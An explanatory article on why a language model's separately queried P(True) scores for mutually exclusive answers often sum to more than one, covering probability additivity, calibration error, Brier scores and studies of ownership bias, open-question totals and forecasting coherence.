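# Why a language model's separate truth scores for competing answers can sum to more than one

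## What does it mean to score each answer separately, and why should the scores sum to one?

A large language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. People who use these models to answer questions often want to know how likely each answer is to be right, so they can check or discard the doubtful ones. A common way to estimate this is to show the model a candidate answer, ask whether it is correct, and read off the probability of the reply "True". When researchers do this for several competing answers to one question, with a separate query for each, the probabilities often add up to well over one, even though at most one of the answers can be right.

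Take the question "Which planet in the solar system has the shortest day?", with the options Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune. Suppose that in four separate queries a model gives Jupiter 0.9, Saturn 0.7, and Uranus and Neptune 0.5 each. These numbers are invented (measured totals run from below one to above three). The scores total 2.6, so the excess (the total minus one) is 1.6. Jupiter is the right answer and has the highest score, so someone who only wanted the best option would choose correctly, but someone who read each score as a probability would think Jupiter almost certain and Saturn more likely right than wrong.

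### Reading a score off the model

The usual score of this kind is P(True). The researcher writes a prompt that contains the question and one proposed answer, and that ends by asking for a verdict of "True" or "False". The model then computes its probabilities for the next token, and the researcher reads two of them: $p_T$ for "True" and $p_F$ for "False". The score is

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_T}{p_T + p_F}$$

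The probability of "True" is divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False" because the model also puts some probability on other continuations, such as the first word of an explanation. If "True" gets 0.81, "False" gets 0.09 and everything else gets 0.10, the score is 0.81/0.90 = 0.9. The remainder is usually small. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) found that the reply words they were looking for took a median 0.968 of the probability in Qwen3.8-27B, a model with publicly released weights. The exact words vary; in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, for example, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) ask whether the candidate is correct and compare "Yes" with "No". The two verdicts within one query sum to one by construction, but no such constraint applies to scores from different queries.

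Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Large models had given them reliable probabilities when choosing among lettered options, but that task only requires weighing the options against each other. They wanted to know whether a model could judge each option independently. They first tried replacing the last option with "none of the above", which greatly reduced accuracy, so they instead asked the model whether a given answer was true or false. For each multiple-choice question, they tested the right answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer separately. The scores of their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, closely matched how often the answers were actually true, except near 0 and 1, where the model was overconfident. This test pooled scores across many questions and did not add up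 the scores of all the competing answers to any one question. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) still uses the method and defines it in the same way.

A model can also write its confidence down. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) prompted chat models for a best guess and "the probability that it is correct (0.0 to 1.0)", partly because the companies behind popular models often withhold token probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) instead offered seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", and mapped them to evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. Wang and Stengel-Eskin use the term "verbalized confidence" for both P(True) and written numbers, but they are different measurements, because a written number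 is part of the model's output text, while P(True) is calculated from token probabilities that an ordinary chat user never sees.

Token probabilities and written probabilities can also disagree. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B in separate queries whether a label applied and whether it did not, the two token probabilities summed to 0.74 on average, while the two written probabilities summed to 1.05. Written probabilities are also coarse. Of the 960 that Li and colleagues collected, 70% were either 0.95 or 0.05. P(True) can in principle take any value from zero to one, but it is often close to one. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) documents this pattern, known as saturation, for many models on scientific questions.

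### The additivity rule

Answers to a question are mutually exclusive if at most one can be true, and exhaustive if at least one is true. The four planets meet both conditions, since only one planet has the shortest day and that planet is on the list.

The rest follows from the standard axioms of probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out in Andrey Kolmogorov's version of 1933. No probability is negative. The event that covers every possibility has probability 1. And if two events cannot happen together, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities; this last axiom is the additivity rule. Write $A_1$ for "Jupiter is right", $A_2$ for "Saturn is right", and so on. Then

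$$P(A_1) + P(A_2) + P(A_3) + P(A_4) = P(A_1 \text{ or } A_2 \text{ or } A_3 \text{ or } A_4) = 1$$

The first equality needs the answers to be exclusive and the second needs them to be exhaustive. (A person who bought bets at prices of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5 would lose money whichever planet won.)

The sum of the statements' probabilities is also the expected number of true statements, whether or not they exclude each other. A total of 2.6 therefore means expecting 2.6 of these four planets to have the shortest day. Reading the sum this way also makes it easy to see what the total should be when one of the conditions fails.

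Suppose Mars replaces Jupiter in the list. The options still exclude each other, but they no longer cover every possibility, so the total should fall below one. A forecaster who thought Jupiter 60% likely and Saturn 40% would give the new list a total of 0.4. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) states the general rule that the total for mutually exclusive answers should be at most one, and exactly one only if the set is exhaustive. This matters for open questions, where the model itself supplies the candidates and all of them may be wrong. Wang and Stengel-Eskin correct scores by dividing them by the total, but never by less than one. Otherwise the correction would raise Saturn from 0.4 to 1 merely because the true answer was missing from the list.

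If several answers are right, the answers aren't mutually exclusive, and a total above one may be correct. For example, if the question is which of the same four planets has rings, the correct total is 4, because all four do. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, give the example of an over-the-counter drug for a headache, where acetaminophen and ibuprofen are both good answers.

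Less obvious failures occur in ordinary test sets. An option such as "all of the above" does not exclude the others, and it makes little sense when shown alone. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) counted 78 questions with this type of option among the 1,140 they drew from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. Other questions ask which statement is false. Every option but one is then true, so "is this true?" is the wrong question for finding the answer. About a fifth of the questions in the Spanish medical residency examination take this form, and *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) avoids the problem by asking whether each option is "the one to mark". Free-text answers can include duplicates, such as "Washington" and "George Washington", and counting both inflates the total. Wang and Stengel-Eskin use a separate model to detect when one claim implies another,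 and give each duplicate less weight. In the simplest case, three wordings of the same answer count a third each.

Even with a well-formed question, the derivation assumes that all the scores come from a single probability function. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this assumption even across separate conversations, and so treats confidence of 0.9 in one answer and 0.8 in a rival as logically impossible. Wang and Stengel-Eskin are more lenient because each prompt mentions a different answer, so each score rests on slightly different information and a total above one may not be strictly irrational. Their argument works only if being asked about an answer is evidence for it. When a researcher asks about all four planets in turn, the questions aren't evidence for any of the answers, but a single query doesn't show that the researcher is doing this.

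Psychologists call scores subadditive when the probability of the whole, here 1, is less than the sum of its parts, here 2.6. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, reported that people's probability judgments for two rival hypotheses sum to one, while judgments for more than two are subadditive. Mathematicians use a weaker definition that also allows equality: a function is subadditive if $P(A \text{ or } B) \le P(A) + P(B)$. Every probability measure satisfies this, because the sum counts any overlap twice. (Heads has probability 0.5 on each of two coin tosses, which sum to 1, but the probability of at least one head is 0.75.) Events that exclude each other have no overlap, so a probability measure must give equality. The planet scores are wrong because they sum to more than the probability of the whole.

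### Four formats

Researchers collect scores for competing answers in four main formats. Scoring is separate if each query yields a score for only one option, whether or not the other options are visible, and joint if one prompt lists all the options and yields scores for all of them.

- One option shown alone. The query contains the question and a single candidate, so four options take four queries. Wang and Stengel-Eskin work this way. So do Hanna and Feng in one of their conditions, where the model writes a score from 0 to 100 for each option and the highest score wins. The total for four options can lie anywhere between 0 and 4.
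- All options shown, one judged. The query lists the four options, puts one forward as the answer and asks about that one; the researcher then repeats this for the other three. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used this format with P(True), percentages and phrases. Kadavath and colleagues tried a relative of it, in which the model saw five of its own sampled answers before judging one. The total is as free as before, although the rivals are now in plain view.
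- One choice among lettered options. A single prompt lists the options and asks for the letter or number of the right one, and the researcher reads the probability of each label as the next token. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* then divides each probability by their sum. The resulting scores sum to one by arithmetic, so they cannot show an excess.
- A written list of probabilities. The model writes a number for each option, or for each of several guesses of its own, as in some of the prompts of Tian and colleagues. Nothing forces the numbers to sum to one, but the model produces each of them with the earlier ones already in the text. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) divides by the sum whenever the numbers miss one. The same division would turn the planet scores into 0.35, 0.27, 0.19 and 0.19.

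### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

Calibration differs from coherence, which concerns how scores fit with each other. Scores are calibrated if 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are correct, and likewise at every other level. If only 40 of 100 answers scored 0.7 are correct, the scores are overconfident by 0.3 at that level.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses this into one number. The researcher sorts the scores into bins, finds the gap between the mean score and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Suppose one bin holds 60 answers with a mean score of 0.9, of which 42 (70%) are right, and another holds 40 answers with a mean score of 0.5, of which 18 (45%) are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. ECE figures from different papers are not always comparable, because Kadavath and colleagues use only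 the top answer to each question, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues include all four options.

When the ECE is calculated over all the options, it must be above zero if the scores total more than one on average. Exactly one of the four planets is right, so the share correct over all options is 0.25. If the scores totalled 2.6 on every question in a test, they would average 0.65, and the ECE would be at least 0.40 however the researcher drew the bins. Li and colleagues use this reasoning to find miscalibration without knowing any of the right answers. A total of exactly one doesn't show that the scores are accurate, though, since a model could give 1 to Saturn, which is a wrong answer, and 0 to the rest.

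ECE has a blind spot, which Tian and colleagues illustrate with a system that guesses at random between two answers and always reports 50%. Its ECE is perfect, and its scores are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore often report the Brier score too, which is the mean squared difference between each score and the truth, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. For the planets it is

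$$\frac{(0.9-1)^2 + 0.7^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^2}{4} = \frac{0.01 + 0.49 + 0.25 + 0.25}{4} = 0.25$$

Nearly all of the penalty comes from the scores for the three wrong planets. A model that gave every planet 0.25 would have a lower penalty, about 0.19, even though it wouldn't score Jupiter above the others.

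## How far above one do the scores sum?

When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had chat models judge four options one at a time, the average totals ranged from 1.35 to 3.15 out of a possible 4, depending on how they asked for the scores and who appeared to have given the answer. Open questions have no fixed maximum total, because it depends on how many candidate answers the researcher collects, and totals for individual questions have exceeded 9. Some models and tasks give totals close to or below one.

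### Four options, judged one at a time

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six chat models with public weights on questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion). Each model judged every option by P(True), by percentage and by the seven phrases. For the percentages and phrases, the researchers corrected the probability of each allowed reply for how likely that reply was without any question in the prompt, since short replies otherwise have an advantage. They then took the most probable reply.

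The experiment mainly tested whether models are more confident in answers they have given themselves. A chat model receives a conversation as text divided into turns, each marked as the user's or the model's. In one version of the prompt, the user's turn asked the question and listed the options, the model's turn gave one letter as the answer, and the user then asked for the model's confidence in it. In the other version, the letter was in the user's turn, next to the question. The researchers inserted all four letters themselves, one at a time, in both versions, so most of the "own" answers were ones the model would not have picked. The wording also differed slightly when the model gave its confidence as a percentage or a phrase. It was asked to rate "your answer" in the first version and "the answer" in the second, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of whose turn the letter is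 in.

These are the average totals over the six models:

| Method | User's answer | Model's own answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 1.35 | 1.98 | 0.63 |
| Percentage | 2.43 | 3.15 | 0.72 |
| Phrase | 1.35 to 1.93 | 2.42 to 3.01 | 1.07 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues give the totals as ranges over the three methods, roughly 135% to 243% for the user's answers and 198% to 315% for the model's own. Their other results show which method produced each end. The average score per option was higher for the model's own answers by 0.158 with P(True), 0.181 with percentages and 0.268 with phrases, which comes to 0.63, 0.72 and 1.07 over four options. The low ends of the two ranges are 0.63 apart, which fits P(True), and the high ends are 0.72 apart, which fits percentages.

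The calibration errors confirm the match. When the ECE covers all four options, the average total can differ from one by at most four times the ECE. For own answers, the average ECE was 0.288 with P(True) and 0.501 with phrases, so the average totals were at most 2.15 and 3.01. Only percentages could have reached 3.15. For phrases, the same limits give only a range.

Coherent scores for four options sum to one, so they average 0.25. The percentages for the model's own answers averaged 0.79, and even the lowest figure in the table, P(True) for the user's answers, corresponds to an average of 0.34.

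Every prompt listed all four options, so the excess can't come from alternatives missing from the prompt. It also means these totals don't show what the scores would sum to if each option appeared alone.

The models differed widely. Giving the answer in the model's own turn raised the P(True) total by 0.28 for the larger Qwen3 model and by 1.25 for the smaller Gemma 3 model. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was nearly coherent when the user gave the answer. Its ECE with P(True) was 0.022, so its average total was between 0.91 and 1.09. For own answers the same model's total was between 1.35 and 1.45, which means that nearly all of its excess came from the framing. (The base versions of these models, before training for chat, had lower calibration errors on average.)

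Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect an ownership bias. They attribute it to the fact that a model normally writes the answer it finds most probable, so an answer placed in the model's turn looks like one it was already confident in. Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect. The bias was most visible for a group of wrong options that scored close to zero when presented as the user's answer and up to 0.6 when presented as the model's own.

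The researchers repeated the comparison on an open-ended version of MMLU, without listing any options. Own answers still scored higher, by 0.075 with P(True), 0.165 with percentages and 0.196 with phrases. The gaps were similar on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. On the multiple-choice test, own answers also scored higher with GPT-5.2, a proprietary OpenAI model, by 0.076, 0.112 and 0.222 respectively. If those averages cover all four options, as in the main experiment, the framing raised GPT-5.2's totals by about 0.30, 0.45 and 0.89. The researchers report only these differences for GPT-5.2, so its totals could have been close to one or far above it.

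### Counting each free-text answer once

A researcher has to discount duplicate answers before adding up scores on an open question. Suppose a model answers the same question with "12 years", "twelve years" and "nine years", and scores them 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. The plain sum is 2.1, which counts the twelve-year answer twice.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou sort the answers into groups with the same meaning, average the scores within each group, and add up the averages:

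$$S = \sum_{C} \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{y \in C} s(y)$$

Here $C$ runs over the groups, $|C|$ is the number of answers in a group, and $s(y)$ is the score of answer $y$. The two wordings of "12 years" average 0.7 and "nine years" also has 0.7, so the total is 1.4. A language model sorts the answers into groups, and if it puts two wordings of one answer in different groups, that answer counts twice. Matta and colleagues cite audits that found similar sorting about 94% accurate on short factual questions.

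Wang and Stengel-Eskin use weights instead of groups. They start from the model's main answer $c_0$ and a set of distractors, and compute

$$\text{total} = s(c_0) + \sum_{c} w_{\text{unique}}(c)\, w_{\text{contra}}(c)\, s(c)$$

Both weights come from the separate inference model that detects when one claim implies or contradicts another. The uniqueness weight of a distractor is

$$w_{\text{unique}}(c) = \frac{1}{\sum_{c'} P(c' \text{ implies } c)}$$

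where $c'$ runs over all the distractors, including $c$ itself. A distractor that only it implies has a weight of 1. Two wordings of one answer have a weight of one half each, so together they contribute the average of their scores, as in the grouping formula.

The contradiction weight accounts for overlap between a distractor and the main answer. It is the probability that the two contradict each other, averaged over both orders of input to the inference model. A distractor that only rewords the main answer has a weight near zero, so it adds almost nothing to the sum.

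In one of Wang and Stengel-Eskin's examples, both weights lower the sum. They asked Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, what Carla kept in her cello case in the film *The Living Daylights*. The reference answer is a machine gun, and the model's main answer was "a gun", with a P(True) of 1.00. Its distractors included "a jar of pickles" at 0.99 and "a jar of pickled gherkins" at 1.00. Each had a uniqueness weight of about one half, so together they added about as much as one answer. Another distractor, "a secret weapon", scored 0.97 but added only 0.05. Its contradiction weight was 0.10, because a secret weapon can be a gun, and its uniqueness weight was 0.54. The ten scores sum to 7.83 without weights and to 5.91 with them. Most of the weighted sum comes from a bomb, a stash of drugs, a set of keys and a jar of spiders, all of which scored above 0.8.

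A cello case can hold both a gun and a set of keys, so these answers exclude each other only when a quiz question expects one object. The inference model still treated them as full contradictions.

The weights are also only approximate when one answer is a special case of another. Suppose the main answer is "a bomb", with a score of 0.1, and the distractors are "a gun" at 0.9 and "a machine gun" at 0.6. These scores are coherent, because the 0.9 for a gun includes the 0.6 for a machine gun. But "a machine gun" implies "a gun" and not the reverse, so "a gun" gets a weight of one half and "a machine gun" a weight of one. The weighted total is 0.1 + 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.15, and the excess over one comes from the weights rather than the model's scores.

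Leaving overlap uncorrected does more harm. Wang and Stengel-Eskin divided each main answer's score by the total, using Qwen3-8B on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. The ECE of the original scores was 0.240. Dividing by the total reduced it to 0.171 when the total included the weights for overlap, but raised it to 0.358 when it didn't. Dividing by a plain sum penalises answers that the model can word in several ways. If the model gives 1.0 to the right answer and to each of nine rewordings, the right answer's score falls to 0.1.

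### Totals on open questions

Matta and colleagues applied their formula to 1,500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard even for leading models. Their main model was a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen that reasons before it answers. They sampled 16 answers to each question, scored each answer and computed how far the total was from one. The average distance was 4.132 with P(True) and 5.055 with a stated probability.

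The distance from one doesn't show whether a total is above or below one. But scores are never negative, so a total below one can be at most one away from it. Average distances of about four and five must therefore come mostly from totals above one. If every total exceeded one, the average totals would be 5.1 and 6.1. Even if a tenth of the questions had a total of zero, the average total for P(True) would still be 4.9.

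The two figures don't cleanly compare the two methods, because the prompts also framed the answer differently. For the stated probability, Matta and colleagues continued the conversation in which the model had just answered and asked how likely its guess was to be correct. For P(True), they wrote a prompt that called the answer a "proposed answer" and didn't say whose it was. Only the stated probabilities had the own-answer framing that raised totals on MMLU, and this framing may account for some of the gap between 4.132 and 5.055.

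These totals are larger than those on MMLU mainly because there are more answers to add up. Each group of answers can contribute at most one, so a total of six needs at least six different answers. When the scores are close to one, the total roughly equals the number of different answers. A model that gave every answer 0.9 would have a total of 1.8 if its 16 samples contained two different answers, and 7.2 if they contained eight. Drawing more samples, or raising the sampling temperature (which makes less probable words more common), would tend to increase the total without changing how the model scores any single answer. The MMLU total of 3.15 comes from an average score of 0.79, so it indicates at least as much overconfidence as a total of six from eight answers, where the average is 0.75.

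The method of collecting candidates matters for the same reason. Independent samples often repeat the most probable answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin mostly use beam search, which keeps a list of the most probable partial answers and extends them in parallel, so ten candidates are ten different strings. They choose candidates the model is likely to accept because they want to measure the full excess.

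Wang and Stengel-Eskin give two examples in which totals from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in 2025, were far above one. The question in both was how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia, and the right answer is three. With P(True), the model's main answer, "17 years", scored 0.85, and "three years" and "11 years" both scored 0.90. The weighted total for ten candidates was 6.19. When the researchers asked for written percentages instead, the candidates were the numbers from 1 to 10. Eight of them received 100%, five and ten received 80%, and the total was 9.56. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the totals are weak evidence about the average question. Over whole test sets, totals tend to be higher when the model's main answer is wrong.

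When the candidates don't include the right answer, coherent scores sum to less than one, as in the list with Mars in place of Jupiter. The distance from one therefore understates the excess on questions where none of the 16 samples was right.

Matta and colleagues also measured the distance for stated probabilities in eight other models, on 200 questions each. Five had average distances above 3.5, up to 7.5 for Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters. They caution that distances above one can arise when a model mixes fractions and percentages. But the procedure discarded any number outside 0 to 1, and a handful of ordinary scores near one is enough to produce such distances.

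The other three models had distances of one or slightly less, and for the two smallest this was because their totals were near zero. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters had a distance of exactly 1.000 on every question. It answered none of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of zero, so its stated probability must have been zero for every answer. Although perfectly calibrated, these zeros are coherent only if the model assigned all its probability to answers outside the 16 samples.

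#### Why sampling frequencies always sum to one

Researchers can also score an answer by how often the model gives it. If 8 of 16 samples say 1980, 5 say 1985 and 3 say 1990, the scores are 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19. They sum to one because each sample counts toward exactly one answer. Matta and colleagues include this method in their test as a reference point, and its distance from one is zero for every model. The frequencies would sum to one even if the model chose its answers at random.

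Sampling frequencies also differ from P(True) because they measure how likely the model is to produce an answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that, for only 592 of the same 1,000 TriviaQA questions, Qwen3-8B gave its highest P(True) score to the candidate it was most likely to generate.

### Questions with several right answers

The scores alone can't distinguish overconfidence from a question with several right answers, such as the one about planets with rings. Wang and colleagues built a set of 12,000 questions for which they know every right answer, so the two can be told apart. The questions cover six areas, including awards, political offices and rivers, and each has one, two, four or six right answers. Many use a template, such as one that asks the model to name one person who received a certain prize between two years. Widening the range of years adds right answers without changing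 the kind of question.

For Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the average P(True) of the model's answer hardly changed as the number of right answers grew. It was 0.79 with one right answer, 0.79 with two, 0.77 with four and 0.75 with six. That is how a judgment of correctness should behave, since a person's having won a prize in 1990 doesn't become less true because five others also won it. If the model gave each of six right answers 0.75, they would total 4.5, which is below the correct total of 6. Anyone who assumed a single right answer would see an excess of 3.5. (Wang and colleagues scored the answer the model gave, right or wrong, and did not add up scores for all the right ones, so 4.5 is only what their averages suggest.)

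Sampling frequencies err in the opposite direction, with sums that are too low. In Wang and colleagues' headache example, 6 of 20 samples name acetaminophen and 12 name ibuprofen. Their scores of 0.3 and 0.6 sum to 0.9, but the total should be 2 because both answers are right. Across the test set, the average frequency score of the same Llama model's answers fell from 0.51 on questions with one right answer to 0.36 on questions with six, while the model's accuracy rose from 48% to 62%.

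How often a second right answer could explain a total above one depends on the test set. The SimpleQA questions that Matta and colleagues used have unambiguous answers, so a second right answer can explain few of their large totals. MMLU questions have four options, with one marked correct. A second right answer is more likely with everyday questions, which may have several acceptable answers that nobody has listed.

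### Totals near or below one

Not every model gives scores that sum to more than one. Li and colleagues tested two models on 160 items, each with three mutually exclusive labels. In 100 of the items, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it was to judge what a medical abstract implies about a research question. The researchers asked about each label in a separate query, and every query defined all three labels and stated that exactly one applied. One of the models was Jev, a commercial system from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. Its three scores summed to 1.14 on average and to more than one on 159 of the 160 items.

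Their other model, Qwen3.8-27B, had an average total of 0.71 when they read the scores from its token probabilities, and its total was below one on 132 items. It tended to answer "no". In 196 of 480 pairs of queries, it rejected both the statement that a label applied and the statement that it did not. A total below one can therefore reflect a preference for one of the two reply words, and the same may hold for some totals above one. Older Qwen models had totals above one on MMLU, but the tasks and prompts differ too much to show that newer versions have become more cautious.

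The totals closest to one come from forecasts. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four non-overlapping ranges that cover every case: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a rise of up to one standard deviation, and a larger rise. Each query described all four ranges and asked the model to write the probability of one event. The 14 events were the four ranges and every combination of two or three of them.

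Andrews and Sarkar do not report totals. Their measure is the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading at the model's probabilities, per dollar staked, and this puts a limit on how far the total can be from one. Suppose the four ranges have a total of $T$, which is more than one. A bettor who sells a quarter of a one-dollar bet on each range collects $T/4$ and pays out exactly a quarter of a dollar whatever happens, for a sure profit of $(T-1)/4$. If the total is below one, the bettor buys instead. The largest guaranteed profit $\ell$ can't be smaller than this, so

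$$|T - 1| \le 4\ell$$

GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, had the lowest average profit, 0.002, so its totals were within about 0.008 of one on average. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, 0.199, so its totals could be up to 0.8 away from one on average. The actual distance could be much smaller, because some of the profit may come from other contradictions, such as between the probabilities of an event and its opposite. The other 13 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, had average profits between these two.

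The forecasts may have been coherent because the model could count how many of the 60 returns fell in each range, but the evidence is mixed. Printing the counts in the prompt made GPT-OSS-120B more coherent, while instructing it to do the counting itself made it much less so. When the person asking added an irrelevant remark, such as having a gut feeling of around 70% or feeling "really optimistic", the guaranteed profit rose, in the worst cases by about a factor of ten. Even a tenfold rise would keep the average total within roughly 0.1 of one, far closer than any average in the MMLU table.

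Published forecasts may not show an excess, because developers can remove it before publication. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) describes a system that keeps the probabilities of all the candidates in an election, or all the teams in a competition, from adding up to more than 100%.

Scores that sum to exactly one can still be incoherent. Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, studied models that answer questions about images by giving each option a probability, all from a single prompt, so the probabilities always sum to one. When the researchers merged two options into one, "A or B", the smallest model gave the merged option an average of 11.5 percentage points less than it had given A and B together. In one case it gave "upper left" 0.98 as a separate option but only 0.31 to an option that combined "upper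 left" with "bottom right".

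## What does a total above one reveal about wrong answers?

If at most one of the competing answers is right, a total above one means the wrong answers together received at least the excess, because the right answer can score no more than one. This holds even when nobody knows which answer is right. There is also some evidence that totals are higher on questions the model answers wrongly, although part of that difference may come from how researchers collect the candidate answers.

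### The minimum score on wrong answers

Let $T$ be the total score for one question, $s_r$ the score of the right answer, and $W$ the sum of the scores of all the wrong answers. Since $T = s_r + W$,

$$W = T - s_r = (T - 1) + (1 - s_r)$$

The wrong answers' scores therefore sum to $W$, which equals the excess, $T - 1$, plus the right answer's shortfall, $1 - s_r$. No score can be above one, so the shortfall is never negative, and $W$ is at least as large as the excess.

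The planet scores have an excess of 1.6, so the wrong planets' scores must sum to at least 1.6, whichever planet is right. Jupiter is right and scored 0.9, so they actually sum to 1.7. If Saturn, which scored 0.7, had been right, they would have summed to 1.9.

The individual scores can give a higher minimum for $W$. The right answer's score can't exceed the highest score, so $W$ is at least the total minus the highest score. For the planets, this minimum is 2.6 − 0.9 = 1.7, which is the exact value of $W$ because the highest-scoring planet is the right answer.

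The minimum of $T - 1$ still holds if the right answer is missing from the list, because the wrong answers then account for the whole total. It doesn't hold if several answers are right. With $m$ right answers, the wrong answers' scores must sum to at least $T - m$. Four planets have rings, so a total of 4 for the question "Which planet has rings?" is no evidence that any wrong answer scored above zero.

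The same arithmetic applies to averages over many questions. The highest average total on MMLU was 3.15, so the three wrong options together averaged at least 2.15, or about 0.72 each. Many of them must also have scored above 0.5. If $n$ of the four options score above 0.5, they add at most 1 each and the others add at most 0.5 each, so the total is at most $n + 0.5(4 - n)$. An average total of 3.15 therefore requires $n$ to average at least 2.3. Only one of those options can be right, so the model rated an average of at least 1.3 wrong options per question as more likely true than false.

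### The minimum calibration error

If each question has $k$ options, one of them right, and the average total $\bar{T}$ is above one, the scores are too high by $(\bar{T} - 1)/k$ on average. As with the planets, the ECE over all the options must be at least that large.

To see why no choice of bins can hide this, let bin $b$ contain a fraction $w_b$ of all the options, with a mean score of $c_b$ and a share correct of $a_b$. Then

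$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b w_b\,|c_b - a_b| \;\ge\; \Big|\sum_b w_b\,(c_b - a_b)\Big| = \frac{|\bar{T} - 1|}{k}$$

The inequality holds because positive and negative gaps cancel in the second sum but not in the first. The two sides are equal only if all nonzero gaps have the same sign.

With P(True) and the answer in the model's own turn, the scores for the four answers to an MMLU question summed to 1.98 on average. The excess over one means that the ECE must be at least 0.98/4 = 0.245. The measured ECE averaged 0.288, so the excess alone accounts for about 85% of the calibration error. The rest arises because some scores were too low.

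The Brier score depends much less on the excess. A mean squared error is at least the square of the mean error. That minimum is only 0.06 here, while the Brier scores that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured in this condition average 0.297. Most of that score comes from errors on individual options that an average total can't capture. A model that gave every option 0.25 regardless of the question would have scored 0.188, better than five of the six models. The larger Llama model did slightly better than that, at 0.183.

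### Errors that the total doesn't reveal

An average total of one can hide large errors. Totals of 0.4 on one question and 1.6 on the next average one, and the minimum ECE is zero. But if the model gave all four options 0.1 on the first question and 0.4 on the second, its actual ECE would be 0.15. Averaging each total's distance from one, as Matta and colleagues did on SimpleQA, keeps the errors from canceling out and gives 0.6 in this example.

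Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee coherent scores. Suppose a test has two questions with two options each. On the first question, the model gives both options 2/3. On the second, it gives the right option 2/3 and the wrong option 0. Two of the three options that scored 2/3 are right, and the option that scored 0 is wrong, so the ECE is zero. But the scores total 1.33 on the first question and 0.67 on the second, so neither set is coherent. The close match that Kadavath and colleagues found between pooled scores and frequencies therefore doesn't establish what the scores for individual questions added up to.

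Coherent scores can also be confidently wrong, as when a model gives 1 to Saturn and 0 to the other planets. All of $W$ then comes from the right answer's shortfall, which nobody can calculate without knowing the right answer.

Researchers often measure calibration only on the model's top answer, so a model can look very well calibrated even when it gives wrong options high scores. Suppose that on each of ten questions a model gives its top answer 0.9 and the other three options 0.8, and that nine of the ten top answers are right. The top answers are perfectly calibrated, but the scores for each question sum to 3.3, and the ECE over all the options is 0.575. This doesn't matter to someone who sees only the top answer, but the 0.8 scores would mislead anyone who asked the model to check an answer from another source.

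### Totals on right and wrong answers

If totals far above one were more common on questions the model gets wrong, a high total could serve as a warning about the model's main answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested this with Qwen3-8B on their 1,000 TriviaQA questions. They collected ten candidate answers for each question, scored each one alone with P(True), and added up the scores using the overlap weights. They then compared the totals when the model's main answer was right and when it was wrong.

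Wang and Stengel-Eskin set out three possible outcomes:

- If the model is suggestible, meaning that it tends to accept a claim because the prompt contains it, and most of all where it knows little, totals should be higher on the questions it gets wrong.
- If the model recognises what it doesn't know, it should reject all its candidates on those questions. Totals would then be near zero when the main answer is wrong and near one when it is right.
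- If the model's errors are firm misconceptions, it should treat a wrong main answer as it treats a right one, and the two groups should have similar totals.

The result was mixed, but on balance it favoured suggestibility. The model gave many wrong answers a score near zero, as would be expected if its scores reflected its lack of knowledge. But the totals for questions the model got wrong had a long upper tail, and their mean and median were both higher than for questions it got right.

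When a model doesn't know the answer, its scores can coherently total anything from near zero to one. For example, a model that had narrowed someone's birth year down to ten possibilities could give each of them 0.1, for a total of one. But coherent scores for mutually exclusive answers never total more than one, so they couldn't produce the long upper tail. Coherent totals should also be lower, not higher, when the main answer is wrong, because the candidates should include the right answer less often on those questions.

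The two groups probably differed even more in $W$, the sum of their wrong answers' scores, than in their totals. We get $W$ by subtracting the right answer's score from the total, which removes the main answer's score when that answer is right. When the main answer is wrong, its score stays in $W$, and there may be nothing to subtract because the right answer may not be among the candidates.

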